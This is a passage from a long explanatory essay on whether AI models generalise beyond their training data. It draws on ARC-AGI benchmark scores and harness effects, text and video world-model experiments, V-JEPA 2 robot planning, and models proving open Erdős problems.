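ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people in ten finished each game. A typical person would not finish them all. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48%. In his newsletter issue *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto claims that people reliably score over 90%, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's estimate.

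The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each level, let h be the median number of actions among the people who completed it, and a the number the model took. The level score is (h/a)², with a cap slightly above 1, and later levels have more weight. Suppose a game has five levels. A model completes three of them, with as many actions as the human baseline on level 1, twice as many on level 2 and four times as many on level 3. Its score for the game is

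$$\frac{1\times 1+2\times\frac{1}{4}+3\times\frac{1}{16}}{1+2+3+4+5}\approx 11\%$$

although it completed 60% of the levels. ARC Prize stops a model that has used five times the human median on a level. A model that completed every level just within that limit would score about 4%, so scores below 1% mean that models seldom got past the opening levels.

### Scores from 2020 to 2026

The scores in this table come from the semi-private sets, except for the competition entries, which ran on private ones.

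| Date | Version | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | Competition winner, using program search | About 20% |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | Competition entry, using test-time training | 53.5% |
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | o3 | 75.7% |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% |
| May 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | o3 | 3.0% |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Competition winner, NVARC | 24% |
| February 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% |
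| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |

The launch scores for ARC-AGI-3 have changed since March. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a best score of 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and 0.25% for Opus 4.6. At that point the human baseline was the second-best of ten testers. By April ARC Prize was using the median of those who completed the level, which is easier to match. That should have raised scores, but GPT-5.4's went down, so something else must have changed too.

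OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by late November. The launch benchmarks Zvi Mowshowitz lists in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* don't include ARC-AGI-3.

### Program search

The program that won the 2020 competition had a library of hand-written operations on grids, such as rotating a shape or filling it in. It tried sequences of these operations until one turned every example input into the right output. This works for short rules, but the number of possible sequences grows quickly with their length. With 100 operations, there are a million sequences of three and ten billion of five.

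Case and Danger made the search more selective in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026). Their program favours short rules and uses pattern-matchers to guess which operations are worth trying. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles without any neural network, for $0.000035 each. They consider this on par with the top three competition scores of 2025, although those came from private puzzles. When they combined their program with the 2025 winner, it scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard, compared with 24% for the winner alone in 2025.

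### Test-time training

Test-time training fine-tunes a copy of a model's weights on a new puzzle's examples, then uses the copy to solve the puzzle. If the puzzle has three examples, hiding the output of each in turn can give three practice puzzles for the fine-tuning. Rotating and reflecting these gives 24, and swapping the colours gives many more.

This method produced the 53.5% score on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024. In 2025, NVARC, a team from the chip maker NVIDIA, combined the method with synthetic practice puzzles. Their model had only 4 billion parameters and, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), cost $0.20 per puzzle.

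Test-time training addresses novelty directly by moving the training distribution towards the new case. It fits the coverage explanation, as the few extra examples in the cipher experiments did. But it needs examples with known answers, which many unfamiliar situations outside a benchmark don't provide.

### Reinforcement learning on reasoning

Models trained to reason with reinforcement learning, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, can propose a rule for an ARC puzzle, check it against the examples and try another if it fails. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 solved 75.7% of 100 semi-private puzzles with six attempts at each. The model used 33.5 million tokens in total, about 56,000 per attempt, and cost about $27 per puzzle.

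More expensive systems did not always score higher. In a 2025 comparison by ARC Prize, o3 at its high setting scored 6.5% for $0.83 per puzzle, while o3-pro scored 4.9% for $7.55. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ in cost by more than a thousandfold.

Language models that answer without this kind of reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, according to ARC Prize, which concludes that they can only retrieve patterns from their training data and interpolate between them. These low scores are the strongest support in the ARC results for the view that next-token prediction generalises badly, but they aren't conclusive. A model that must answer immediately can't test a rule against the examples. Its low score could reflect that restriction instead of a lack of relevant knowledge, especially since developers build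 reasoning models from the same kind of pretrained network.

### Did the puzzles become part of training?

ARC Prize believes that leading models became familiar with the first two versions through training, "either incidentally or intentionally". *ARC-AGI-3* describes how this could happen. A developer has a model invent puzzles in the ARC style and solve them, checks the solutions with software, and trains the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of puzzles, little in the private set would be new to the model, even if nobody had leaked the set. This is a larger version of the contamination in the MuSR experiment, where practice on half of a benchmark raised scores on the other half.

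As evidence, ARC Prize cites a line of reasoning from Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained grids of digits and mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor its colour code, but the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, as ARC-AGI does. This is good evidence that the training data included ARC material, but much weaker evidence of deliberate training on millions of puzzles, because the public puzzles had been online for years.

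*PotARCin* (2026) runs a more direct check on ARC-AGI-1, testing whether a model that solves a puzzle can apply the rule it inferred to closely related tasks.

The same dispute arose over ARC-AGI-3 when Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%, nearly four times the previous record. ARC Prize attributed the gain to stronger logical reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public, and could have trained it on similar games without seeing the private ones.

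The Decoder also cites results from Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, on which Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on games of the same genre, though his test can't identify what data Anthropic used. The gains on the two benchmarks are also hard to compare because ARC-AGI-3 squares its efficiency ratio, so a model that halves its actions on a level can quadruple its score there.

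Some of the early failures may have come from the games' format rather than their logic. *DiG-bench* (2026) includes text versions of five public ARC-AGI-3 games, with short strings in place of the large grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level of all five without being told the rules, although its preview version had scored 0.40% on the semi-private games. The comparison is rough because the text versions changed some of the logic and public games are easier than private ones. But it suggests that a model could score much higher on ARC-AGI-3 by getting better at reading the grids, even if it didn't improve at discovering rules.

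ARC Prize denies that reading the grids was the problem. It cites Opus 4.6, which scored 0% on one game by itself and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University, but 0% on another game with or without the harness. However, the harness let the model run Python code to extract information from earlier frames, so it may have made the grids easier to read.

Even if a model had practised on thousands of similar games, so that the format of a new one was in-distribution, it would still have to discover that game's particular rules, which would be out-of-distribution. High scores on the private games are therefore evidence that a model can learn new rules within a familiar type of game, but the results from Witness are a reason to doubt that it can do so equally well outside that type.

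### What a harness lets a model remember

The size of the grids also creates a memory problem. ARC Prize's original harness limited the message history to 175,000 characters and dropped the oldest messages when it grew longer. A frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell, the history could hold at most 42 frames.

OpenAI objected to this in July 2026, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. It also found that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its recent moves and brief notes on them, but it had to work out the game again each turn. OpenAI ran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. *Retained reasoning* keeps the private reasoning from one turn to the next, and *compaction* replaces a long history with a summary instead of deleting the oldest part. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about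 a sixth as many output tokens.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares this 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. The comparison is misleading because OpenAI used the easier public games, while Opus 5's score came from the semi-private ones. The article also includes a response from Chollet, who rules out any harness built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general-purpose settings available to every customer. He acknowledges that different settings for different companies create a "potential parity issue", but considers this acceptable if the settings and costs are reported clearly.

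### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, ARC Prize published results from two harnesses. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness adds OpenAI's retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and total costs for each level of reasoning effort. The costs below are averages per game, for the 55 semi-private games:

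| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost per game, Standard | Cost per game, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $475 | $315 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $678 | $330 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $740 | $342 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $874 | $351 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $694 | $387 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $905 | $426 |

Human testers cost about $13 per game they tried, before bonuses.

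Both columns show the same model, so the gap between 62.7% and 99.9% can't reflect a difference in what it had learned. Much of its apparent failure to understand the games was a failure to retain what it had worked out. The random-walk taxi network had a similar weakness.

The bottom row suggests that retained reasoning isn't the whole explanation. If the model did no private reasoning at that setting, it had none to retain, yet its score rose from 35.2% to 96.7%. Compaction or some other difference between the harnesses must then account for most of that rise. On the Standard harness, no reasoning also beat low reasoning by a wide margin, possibly because a model without private reasoning does more of its work in the visible reply, which it can carry forward. This is a guess, because ARC Prize gives no separate results for the two settings.

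TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is right that people shouldn't compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the harnesses differed. But its headline overstates the harness's role, since on standard harnesses the score still rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra. With OpenAI's memory settings, Sol reached only 38.3% on the easier public games. The Provider Adapter also contains no strategies for the games, unlike a harness that a programmer has built around them.

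Which score is more informative depends on the purpose. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies on equal terms, and believes a future general intelligence should succeed under those conditions. The Provider Adapter is closer to how people use Astra. It is also closer to the human test in one respect, because the people tested could remember their thoughts from one move to the next.

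### World models in the notes

Astra's notes on the games contain short symbolic descriptions of the state. One records the turn number and the player's coordinates, and that the player is carrying nothing and facing west. Others list which control moves which part and the order in which to use the controls. With a third harness, which let it run code, Astra wrote small programs to simulate each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find a route, one to predict the patrols, and one to check the predictions against what happened on the screen.

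These notes and programs come close to the explicit data structure that Marcus found missing from language models, because they cover both the state and how actions change it. To test whether the model relies on a note, an experimenter could change the player's coordinates in it and see whether the next moves fit the false position. Researchers ran a similar test by changing the Othello network's internal representation of the board, but ARC Prize doesn't report one for the notes.

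With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions, because it thought a model would have to explore much more even when it could solve a game. In the spring, Chollet had said in Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* that any rapid improvement on ARC-AGI-3 would be real progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). In September, ARC Prize called Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization" but did not claim that it was AGI. It noted that the games have fixed goals and that the same action in the same state always has the same result, which is seldom true outside the games.

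The games also require almost none of what people learn from experience with particular things, such as how wool or pottery behaves. Players can learn whatever they need by playing. Astra's results are therefore evidence against the claim that these models can't form a world model of a new situation, but they don't test whether text leaves out facts that some new situations depend on.

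## Simulated households and video: whether text is the cause

Changing what a model learns from is one way to test whether models fail because text omits facts. If they do, a text-trained model should handle a completely described household, and a model trained on video should fail less often in new physical situations.

### Kitchens described in full

ALFWorld is a text game about household chores. The player types commands such as "open fridge 1", and the game replies with a description of what happened. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained language models to simulate the game. Given all the commands and replies so far, a model predicts the next reply and whether the player has finished the task.

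This took a lot of training on one game. GPT-4o played 2,420 different tasks and produced 40,000 records of up to 50 turns each. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) on five passes through the records. On test tasks, at least 99.7% of the models' replies matched the game's exactly. Accuracy levelled off at around 20,000 records, so half the data would have worked nearly as well.

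A small error early in a session could still ruin the rest of it. To check for this, the researchers had seven language models play both the real game and the simulated one, then replayed the moves from the simulation in the real game. The table gives average success rates.

| Rooms | Simulator | Real game | Simulation | Simulated moves replayed in the real game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | Qwen2.5 | 61.5% | 58.2% | 59.2% |
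| Main test | Llama 3.1 | 61.5% | 60.6% | 60.1% |
| Same room types, new layouts | Qwen2.5 | 53.6% | 48.7% | 50.6% |
| Same room types, new layouts | Llama 3.1 | 53.6% | 51.5% | 52.0% |
| New room types or layouts | Qwen2.5 | 56.6% | 54.0% | 54.6% |
| New room types or layouts | Llama 3.1 | 56.6% | 53.7% | 53.0% |

On average, the simulated rates stay within five percentage points of the real ones, even in the unfamiliar rooms, but some individual gaps are larger. In the last group of rooms, GPT-4-turbo completed about 75% of tasks in the real game, but only 62% of its sessions from either simulator worked when replayed.

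The rooms were also less new than they sound. The last group mixes new types of room with new layouts, and the study doesn't give the proportions. More importantly, the simulator's prompt listed what was on every surface and inside every closed cupboard, such as a mug in cabinet 3. The model therefore had to apply familiar rules to a new list of objects, without guessing anything about an unfamiliar kitchen, so this tested new combinations rather than new rules.

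The experiment shows that a text-trained model can keep track of a household when the text contains the whole state. Nothing in ALFWorld depends on how far a jumper squashes or how hard a lid presses on a bowl. The result is therefore compatible with the missing-content explanation, under which models should have trouble only where the text is incomplete.

### A shop with unknown stock

WebShop, a simulated online shop, comes closer to testing that prediction. A customer's search terms don't determine what the shop has in stock, so a simulator has to invent the search results. The replayed success rate in WebShop averaged 67% of the real one with Qwen2.5 as the simulator, compared with 96% in ALFWorld.

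When Li and colleagues started the simulation with real search results, the figure for GPT-4o as the player rose from 56% to nearly 100%. Adding the facts removed most of the failure, as the missing-content explanation predicts. But a list of products is easy to write down, so the result doesn't show that a written description of how cloth feels could help as much.

### Language models without special training

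Models that had not practised on these games did much worse at predicting the next reply. In ALFWorld, GPT-5 matched the game's reply 35% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 65%. With three examples in the prompt, the figures rose to 67% and 77%. According to the study, accuracy was often limited in earlier work that relied on prompting alone, including a 2024 test of text games by Wang and colleagues.

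These scores probably underestimate the models' knowledge of kitchens. A reply counts as correct only if it matches the game's wording, and without examples GPT-5 scored ten points below the much smaller GPT-4o-mini. A model can learn the game's phrasing from three examples but hardly how a household works, so much of the 32 points GPT-5 gained with examples must come from learning the format. The best score with examples was still 23 points below the fine-tuned models, and exact matching can't show how much of that gap is also due to phrasing.

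The variety of behaviour in the training data might also matter. In SciWorld, a similar game about science experiments, the researchers compared a simulator trained on 4,000 records from GPT-4o with one trained on 1,000 records from each of four models. They tested both with four players that had contributed no records. The average ratio of replayed to real success was 0.83 with the GPT-4o records and 0.91 with the mixed records. The researchers take this as evidence that a simulator needs training on varied behaviour.

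That evidence is thin, because the whole rise comes from one player. In roughly 200 tasks, GPT-4o-mini's successful replays rose from about 12 to about 20. The other three players' average ratio was 0.94 with either set of records.

### Simulated computers

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from the Qwen Team at Alibaba, used far more data. Its models learned from over 10 million records of AI agents using seven kinds of software, including terminals, web browsers and Android phones, with the contents of each screen written out as text. Training ended with reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate simulation. In one example, the model reads a Python script, works out that it will exhaust the computer's memory and writes the resulting error message.

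The team reports that, on its own benchmark, its models simulate these environments significantly better than leading general-purpose models. The team calls the test "entirely out-of-distribution" because the tasks come from established benchmarks. But the training data cover the same seven kinds of software, so the tasks may be new while the commands and error messages are familiar. None of the seven involves a physical object. Text can fully record a computer's response to a command, but it can only summarise what happens when a suitcase falls over.

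### Video generators and moving balls

For physical situations, a network that has never learned from text is a useful comparison. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained video generators on simulations of balls that move at constant speed, collide, or fall in an arc. The generators were diffusion models, which make a video by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. They received the first three frames of each video and had to produce the other 29.

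In the training videos, the balls had speeds between 1 and 4 and radii between 0.7 and 1.5. The out-of-range tests used balls that were slower, faster (up to a speed of 6), smaller or larger. For constant motion, the largest generator tested on all three scenarios had an average speed error of 0.012 inside the training range and 0.427 outside it. Measuring the speed in a correct video gives an error of 0.010, so 0.012 is almost perfect.

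The contrast is surprising because the task is easy. Three frames are enough to show how fast the ball is moving, and after that the ball just keeps going. More data didn't solve the problem. A medium-sized generator had an out-of-range error of 0.433 after training on 30,000 videos, 0.328 after 300,000 and 0.358 after 3 million.

Kang and colleagues also tested new combinations of familiar objects. They dropped a red ball together with four of eight types of object, such as a jar, a bar or a group of standing sticks. That gives 70 possible combinations, and they kept 10 for testing. Ten people judged whether the generated videos looked physically possible.

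| Combinations in training | Training videos | Implausible videos, familiar combinations | Implausible videos, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 million | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3 million | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 6 million | 2% | 10% |

Even the smallest set contained every pair of object types, but the generator needed many more combinations to handle new ones reliably. The researchers conclude that variety matters more than the amount of data. The table can't separate the two, because each combination came with 100,000 videos, so variety and amount both rose tenfold. Their work on constant motion gives a better comparison. They left a range of speeds out of training, and predictions improved when they put part of that range back without increasing the total number of videos.

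### Copying the nearest training video

In another test, the training balls all moved at speeds of 2.5 to 4.0, and the test balls were slower. The generator tended to speed them up. When training also included mirror images of the videos, so that balls moved in both directions, a slow ball moving right sometimes turned round and went left. Kang and colleagues think the generator was imitating the closest training video instead of following a general rule.

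On speed alone, a ball moving left is a poor match for one moving right, so the explanation makes more sense if the match is between images. At a speed of 1, a ball moves only about 1.3 pixels between frames, so the three opening frames contain little evidence of its direction. Some of the reversals may therefore come from a failure to detect the ball's direction rather than a failure to learn how its motion should continue.

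The experiments with colour are harder to explain that way. The researchers trained a generator on videos of red balls and blue squares, then gave it the opening frames of a blue ball. The ball turned into a blue square. In all 1,400 tests that set colour against shape, the generator kept the colour and changed the shape. As in the cipher experiments, the training data allowed a shortcut, because a network could predict the shape in every training video from the colour.

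Colour may take priority over shape because changing it alters more pixels. Changing the colour of a ball with a radius of 1 alters all of its roughly 515 pixels, while turning it into a square of the same width alters only the corners, or about 141 pixels. Kang and colleagues tested this by replacing the square with a ring, which differs from a ball by more pixels, and found that colour no longer took priority every time.

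This looks like a visual version of the training-objective explanation. A generator trained to reproduce images reduces its error most by getting right whatever covers the most pixels, whether or not it matters to the physics.

The generators were trained without text, so text can't have caused these failures. Missing information can't have caused them either, at least for constant motion, because the opening frames contained what was needed to predict the rest. Text could still harm language models, since the two kinds of model could fail on new cases for different reasons. When a written description of the starting positions and speeds was added for colliding balls, errors outside the training range grew considerably, while errors inside it hardly changed. The researchers suspect that the text gave the generator more patterns to overfit.

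Video also leaves out information. In some of the falling scenes, whether a ball fitted through a gap depended on a difference of about a pixel, and the generator produced a plausible video with the wrong outcome.

### Lamps in an earthquake

Video generators with broader training can do better. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted six of them to predict how a hanging lamp swings when an earthquake shakes the ceiling (*Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*). The training penalty measured only the difference from the correct video, with no equation of motion.

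The best test of new conditions used lamps 0.70 and 1.76 metres long, whereas those in the 5,206 training videos ranged from 0.81 to 1.51 metres. A longer pendulum swings more slowly, so the researchers could calculate the length implied by the motion in each generator's videos. A generator that copied its nearest training case would make the test lamps swing as if they were 0.81 and 1.51 metres long, respectively.

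Three of the six generators, including Wan, went beyond the training range in the right direction in all 36 trials, and a fourth did so in at least 33. Wan's median error in length was at most 6.3%. Two other models, trained on the same lamp videos but no other video, had about half of Wan's error on lamps like those in training, but they extrapolated correctly in only 14 to 18 of the 36 trials. When shown three lamps at once, they merged them into one lamp in the middle, which is what every training video showed.

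Wan and the other adapted generators take a text prompt as well as an image, and *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that an apple in a generated video may fall only because the prompt mentioned falling. The prompt can't explain the lamp results, because it was the same in every case. When the Harbin team supplied false numbers for the lamp's length, the generators still used the length visible in the image.

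The lamp results are therefore evidence against a general claim that video generators only copy their nearest training example. They are much weaker evidence against the coverage explanation, because the generators' original training probably included other swinging objects and may have supplied the variety that the lamp videos lacked. However, none of the six generators produced a normal swing in any of 60 test cases before the adaptation, so they had not already learned the task.

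Pretraining doesn't always help. Kang and colleagues had fine-tuned Stable Video Diffusion, an earlier generator, on their moving balls, and its error rose from 0.051 inside the training range to 0.908 outside it. That was worse than a generator trained from scratch. The training method may explain why the two teams' results differ, since Kang's team fine-tuned for 300,000 steps, while the Harbin team froze the original weights and trained small additions to them for about 37,000. The lamp test also required less extrapolation, because the period of a swing depends on the square root of the length, and the longest test lamp swung only about 8% more slowly than the longest one in training.

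### A law without the right starting point

The lamp experiments also show how a generator can learn a law and still fail to use it. A real pendulum takes slightly longer to complete a wide swing than a narrow one. For a starting angle θ₀ in radians, the period is approximately

$$T(\theta_0)\approx T_n\left(1+\frac{\theta_0^2}{16}\right)$$

where Tₙ is the period of a very small swing. Between 10° and 60° the period grows by about 7%, or 0.14 seconds for a pendulum one metre long. Wide swings were rare in training, and this effect and related ones accounted for only 0.74% of the lamps' squared displacement.

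Five of the six generators nevertheless reproduced it after receiving two seconds of correct motion. Given only a still image of a lamp held at 60°, two of those five left it motionless in the air. The lamps in training had always started at rest, hanging straight down. A single image doesn't show how a lamp is moving, and most of the generators couldn't infer a suitable starting state when the lamp was in an unfamiliar position. The random-walk taxi network had a comparable fault when it lost track of its position.

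Li and colleagues found a different weakness when they trained the video generator Wan on a block that rocks during an earthquake. The block should lose speed each time it hits the floor, but in the generated videos it lost only about 31% of the speed it should have. The figure stayed below half even when the researchers supplied correct earlier frames. They suggest that training puts too little weight on impacts because each one lasts only a moment.

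Results from a wider range of scenes are less encouraging. *Apple-π* (2026), a benchmark for physical reasoning in video, found that generators did worse when a scene combined several physical laws than when it involved gravity, momentum or inertia alone. In a combined scene, the result of one process is the starting point of the next, as when a falling ball lands on a moving one. Scores were also lower for real scenes than for simulated ones, although the laws were the same. Models that generated video and were also better at interpreting the scene scored higher overall, but their scores fell too.

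The survey *World Models* concludes that current video generators learn regularities that accompany physical behaviour but don't enforce physical laws as hard constraints. Nothing constrains Wan to follow the pendulum equation for the lamps either, but after training only on computer-generated lamps, it came close to following the equation for a photograph of a real one.

### Predicting a summary instead of every pixel

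LeCun's answer to these problems is the *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA. A video generator has to predict every pixel, including details nobody could predict, such as the exact folds of a jumper as a suitcase closes. A JEPA predicts only an abstract summary of what comes next. If the summary includes the jumper's position under the bowl but not how it is folded, training does not penalise the model for getting the folds wrong.

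The design has two main parts. An encoder E turns an image or video into a list of numbers, which is the summary. A predictor P takes the summary of what the model has seen so far, x, and where relevant an action, a. It then predicts the summary of what follows, y. Training reduces the distance between the prediction and the true summary:

$$\lVert P(E(x),a)-E(y)\rVert$$

An encoder that gave every scene the same summary would reduce this distance to zero without learning anything, so a JEPA needs an additional method to prevent that.

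A JEPA changes the training objective and doesn't inherently require video, so it addresses the explanation that the objective is at fault more than the explanation that text lacks the necessary content. The nearest equivalent in the taxi experiments, Next-Latent Prediction, improved the compression score only slightly. A JEPA's encoder could also leave important details out of its summary of the input. If the firmness of the jumper seldom affects what the camera sees next, training would do little to make the encoder record it, and the model would learn no more about packing a bowl than one trained on text.

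### V-JEPA 2 and robot arms

The best-known test of the idea is Meta's *V-JEPA 2* (2025). According to *World Models*, it learned from over a million hours of video and then from less than 62 hours of robot video, which taught it how a robot's actions change a scene. To plan, the system summarises a picture of the goal, predicts the summary of the scene that would follow from various sequences of actions, and chooses a sequence whose predicted summary is close to the goal's. It plans again as the robot moves.

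The researchers tried this on robot arms in two laboratories, without extra training there. The table gives the average success rates for picking up two different objects and placing them in a chosen spot. Octo, the comparison system, learned to imitate recorded robot actions.

| System | First object | Second object |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 80% | 65% |
| Octo | 15% | 10% |

These are good results for new surroundings, but the scores in each laboratory are all multiples of 10%, which suggests only about ten attempts at each task. If there were 20 attempts in total, a score of 65% is compatible with a true success rate of about 43% to 82%. V-JEPA 2's lowest average on any of the seven tests was 25%. It was also given intermediate goals for the longer tasks, which helped with planning. To pick up and place an object, it worked towards one goal for 4 steps, a second for 10 and a third for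 4.

The results support LeCun's claim that a model can learn from video to plan physical actions. They don't show that training on text would have failed, because Octo was also trained on recordings of robots. A comparison with Octo also can't show how much of the success came from predicting summaries, since the two systems had different training data and chose actions differently.

V-JEPA 2 appeared before LeCun left Meta, so its results are evidence for his general approach, not for anything AMI Labs has built since. Its training also weakens his comparison with children. It was trained on a million hours of video, more than 60 times the 16,000 hours he estimates a four-year-old has been awake.

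## Unsolved mathematics: new results from trained models

Unsolved mathematical problems can be used to test the argument's conclusion, that models fail when a situation is unlike their training data, because no training text contains their solutions. They can't be used to test whether text lacks content, because a mathematical problem can be written down completely, whereas text may leave out facts about weight and friction that a robot arm needs.

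Models solved many such problems in 2026. Because these models also had reinforcement learning, their successes are only weak evidence about next-token prediction.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath, from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a collection of original maths problems whose answers a program can check. Its hardest tier, Tier 4, contains research-level problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best model solved about 5% of Tier 4 when the tier launched in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

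The two scores come from different sets of problems. The original set had 50, and the corrected set of June 2026 has 43, after a revision that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Those errors can't explain most of the rise, because even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a perfect model would have scored 58%.

These problems were new to the models, but the people who wrote them knew the answers. Problems that nobody has solved are a harder test.

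### Sixty-eight open problems

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left hundreds of unsolved questions. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects them, chose 68 conjectures, still open in August 2026, that he considered the most interesting and difficult. Adamczewski and Bloom gave all 68 to five models in *FrontierMath Erdős*.

A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every step of a Lean proof, and another program checks that the model has proved the exact statement it was given, without extra assumptions. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with up to 72 hours and $300. It could run code and search 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier, but had no internet access.

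A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with Astra, often spending more money, and its total rose to five. Only the first two rows of the table count towards the benchmark score.

| Problem | What Astra established | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
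|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | A graph that is close enough to two-colourable never needs more than three colours | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | The sums of pairs from any n whole numbers have at least about √n different prime factors between them | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Sets with distinct subset sums can be denser than Erdős believed | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | A graph with enough edges contains every tree of a given size | 1 of 3 | $363 |
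| 571 | Every fractional growth rate in a certain range occurs for some two-colourable graph | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 dates from 1931 and concerns sets like {1, 2, 4, 8}, in which no two different selections have the same total. The set {3, 5, 6, 7} also has this property, but its largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that for n numbers the largest must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that no such fraction exists.

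Adamczewski and Bloom made 172 further completed attempts with Astra on 56 of the remaining 63 conjectures, and none succeeded. All of Astra's attempts, including the successful ones, cost over $220,000. But on a first inspection, Astra's four proofs of problem 126 contain three distinct arguments, as do its six disproofs of problem 74. A model reciting a proof from its training data would be more likely to produce the same one each time.

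By 29 October, mathematicians or models had solved 17 of the benchmark's 68 problems, according to its web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release that month.

### A short proof about trees

Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, has a proof short enough to follow. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with lines, called edges, joining some pairs of them. A tree is a connected graph with no loops. The conjecture is that a graph with n vertices and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges contains every tree with k vertices, provided n is at least k.

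For trees with four vertices, the graph needs more than n edges. Two separate triangles have six vertices and six edges, but neither triangle can contain a four-vertex tree, so n edges are not enough. If one more edge joins the triangles, both possible four-vertex trees appear. Mathematicians already had an easy proof that twice the conjectured number of edges was enough.

Astra's proof counts the same set of pairs in two ways. Each pair consists of an ordering v₁, …, vₙ of the vertices and an index j > 1 for which an edge joins vⱼ to v₁. Each vertex comes first in (n − 1)! orderings, and every edge has two ends, so a graph with m edges has 2m(n − 1)! pairs.

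For the second count, choose a tree T and one of its vertices as the root. Let C(T) be the number of pairs for which the vertices from v₁ to vⱼ contain a copy of T with its root at v₁. An induction, which builds up from smaller trees, shows that

$$2m(n-1)!\le C(T)+(k-2)\,n!$$

If the graph contains no copy of T, then C(T) is zero. Dividing both sides by 2(n − 1)! gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2, so a graph with more than (k − 2)n/2 edges must contain T. For the two triangles, both sides equal 1,440 before the division.

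The simplest step of such an induction attaches one new vertex to the tree's root. For any order of the vertices, we can go through the neighbours of v₁ in turn until the smaller tree first appears. Every later neighbour lies outside that copy, so it can serve as the new vertex. In each order, the larger tree therefore misses at most one pair that the smaller tree had. The total missed is at most n!, which is how much (k − 2)n! grows when k rises by one. Trees that branch farther from the root need a longer argument.

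Counting in two ways and building up from smaller trees are standard techniques. The choice of what to count seems to be new, and mathematicians had apparently missed it for over sixty years. Adamczewski and Bloom call the proof "surprisingly short and elegant", but they warn that the novelty of such solutions is hard to judge, because a small change to a known method may solve even a famous problem. They add that mathematicians have not yet properly digested the five solutions.

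Other results needed less familiar combinations of ideas. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. The model used a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before, according to Quanta Magazine, and related techniques solved other important problems within days.

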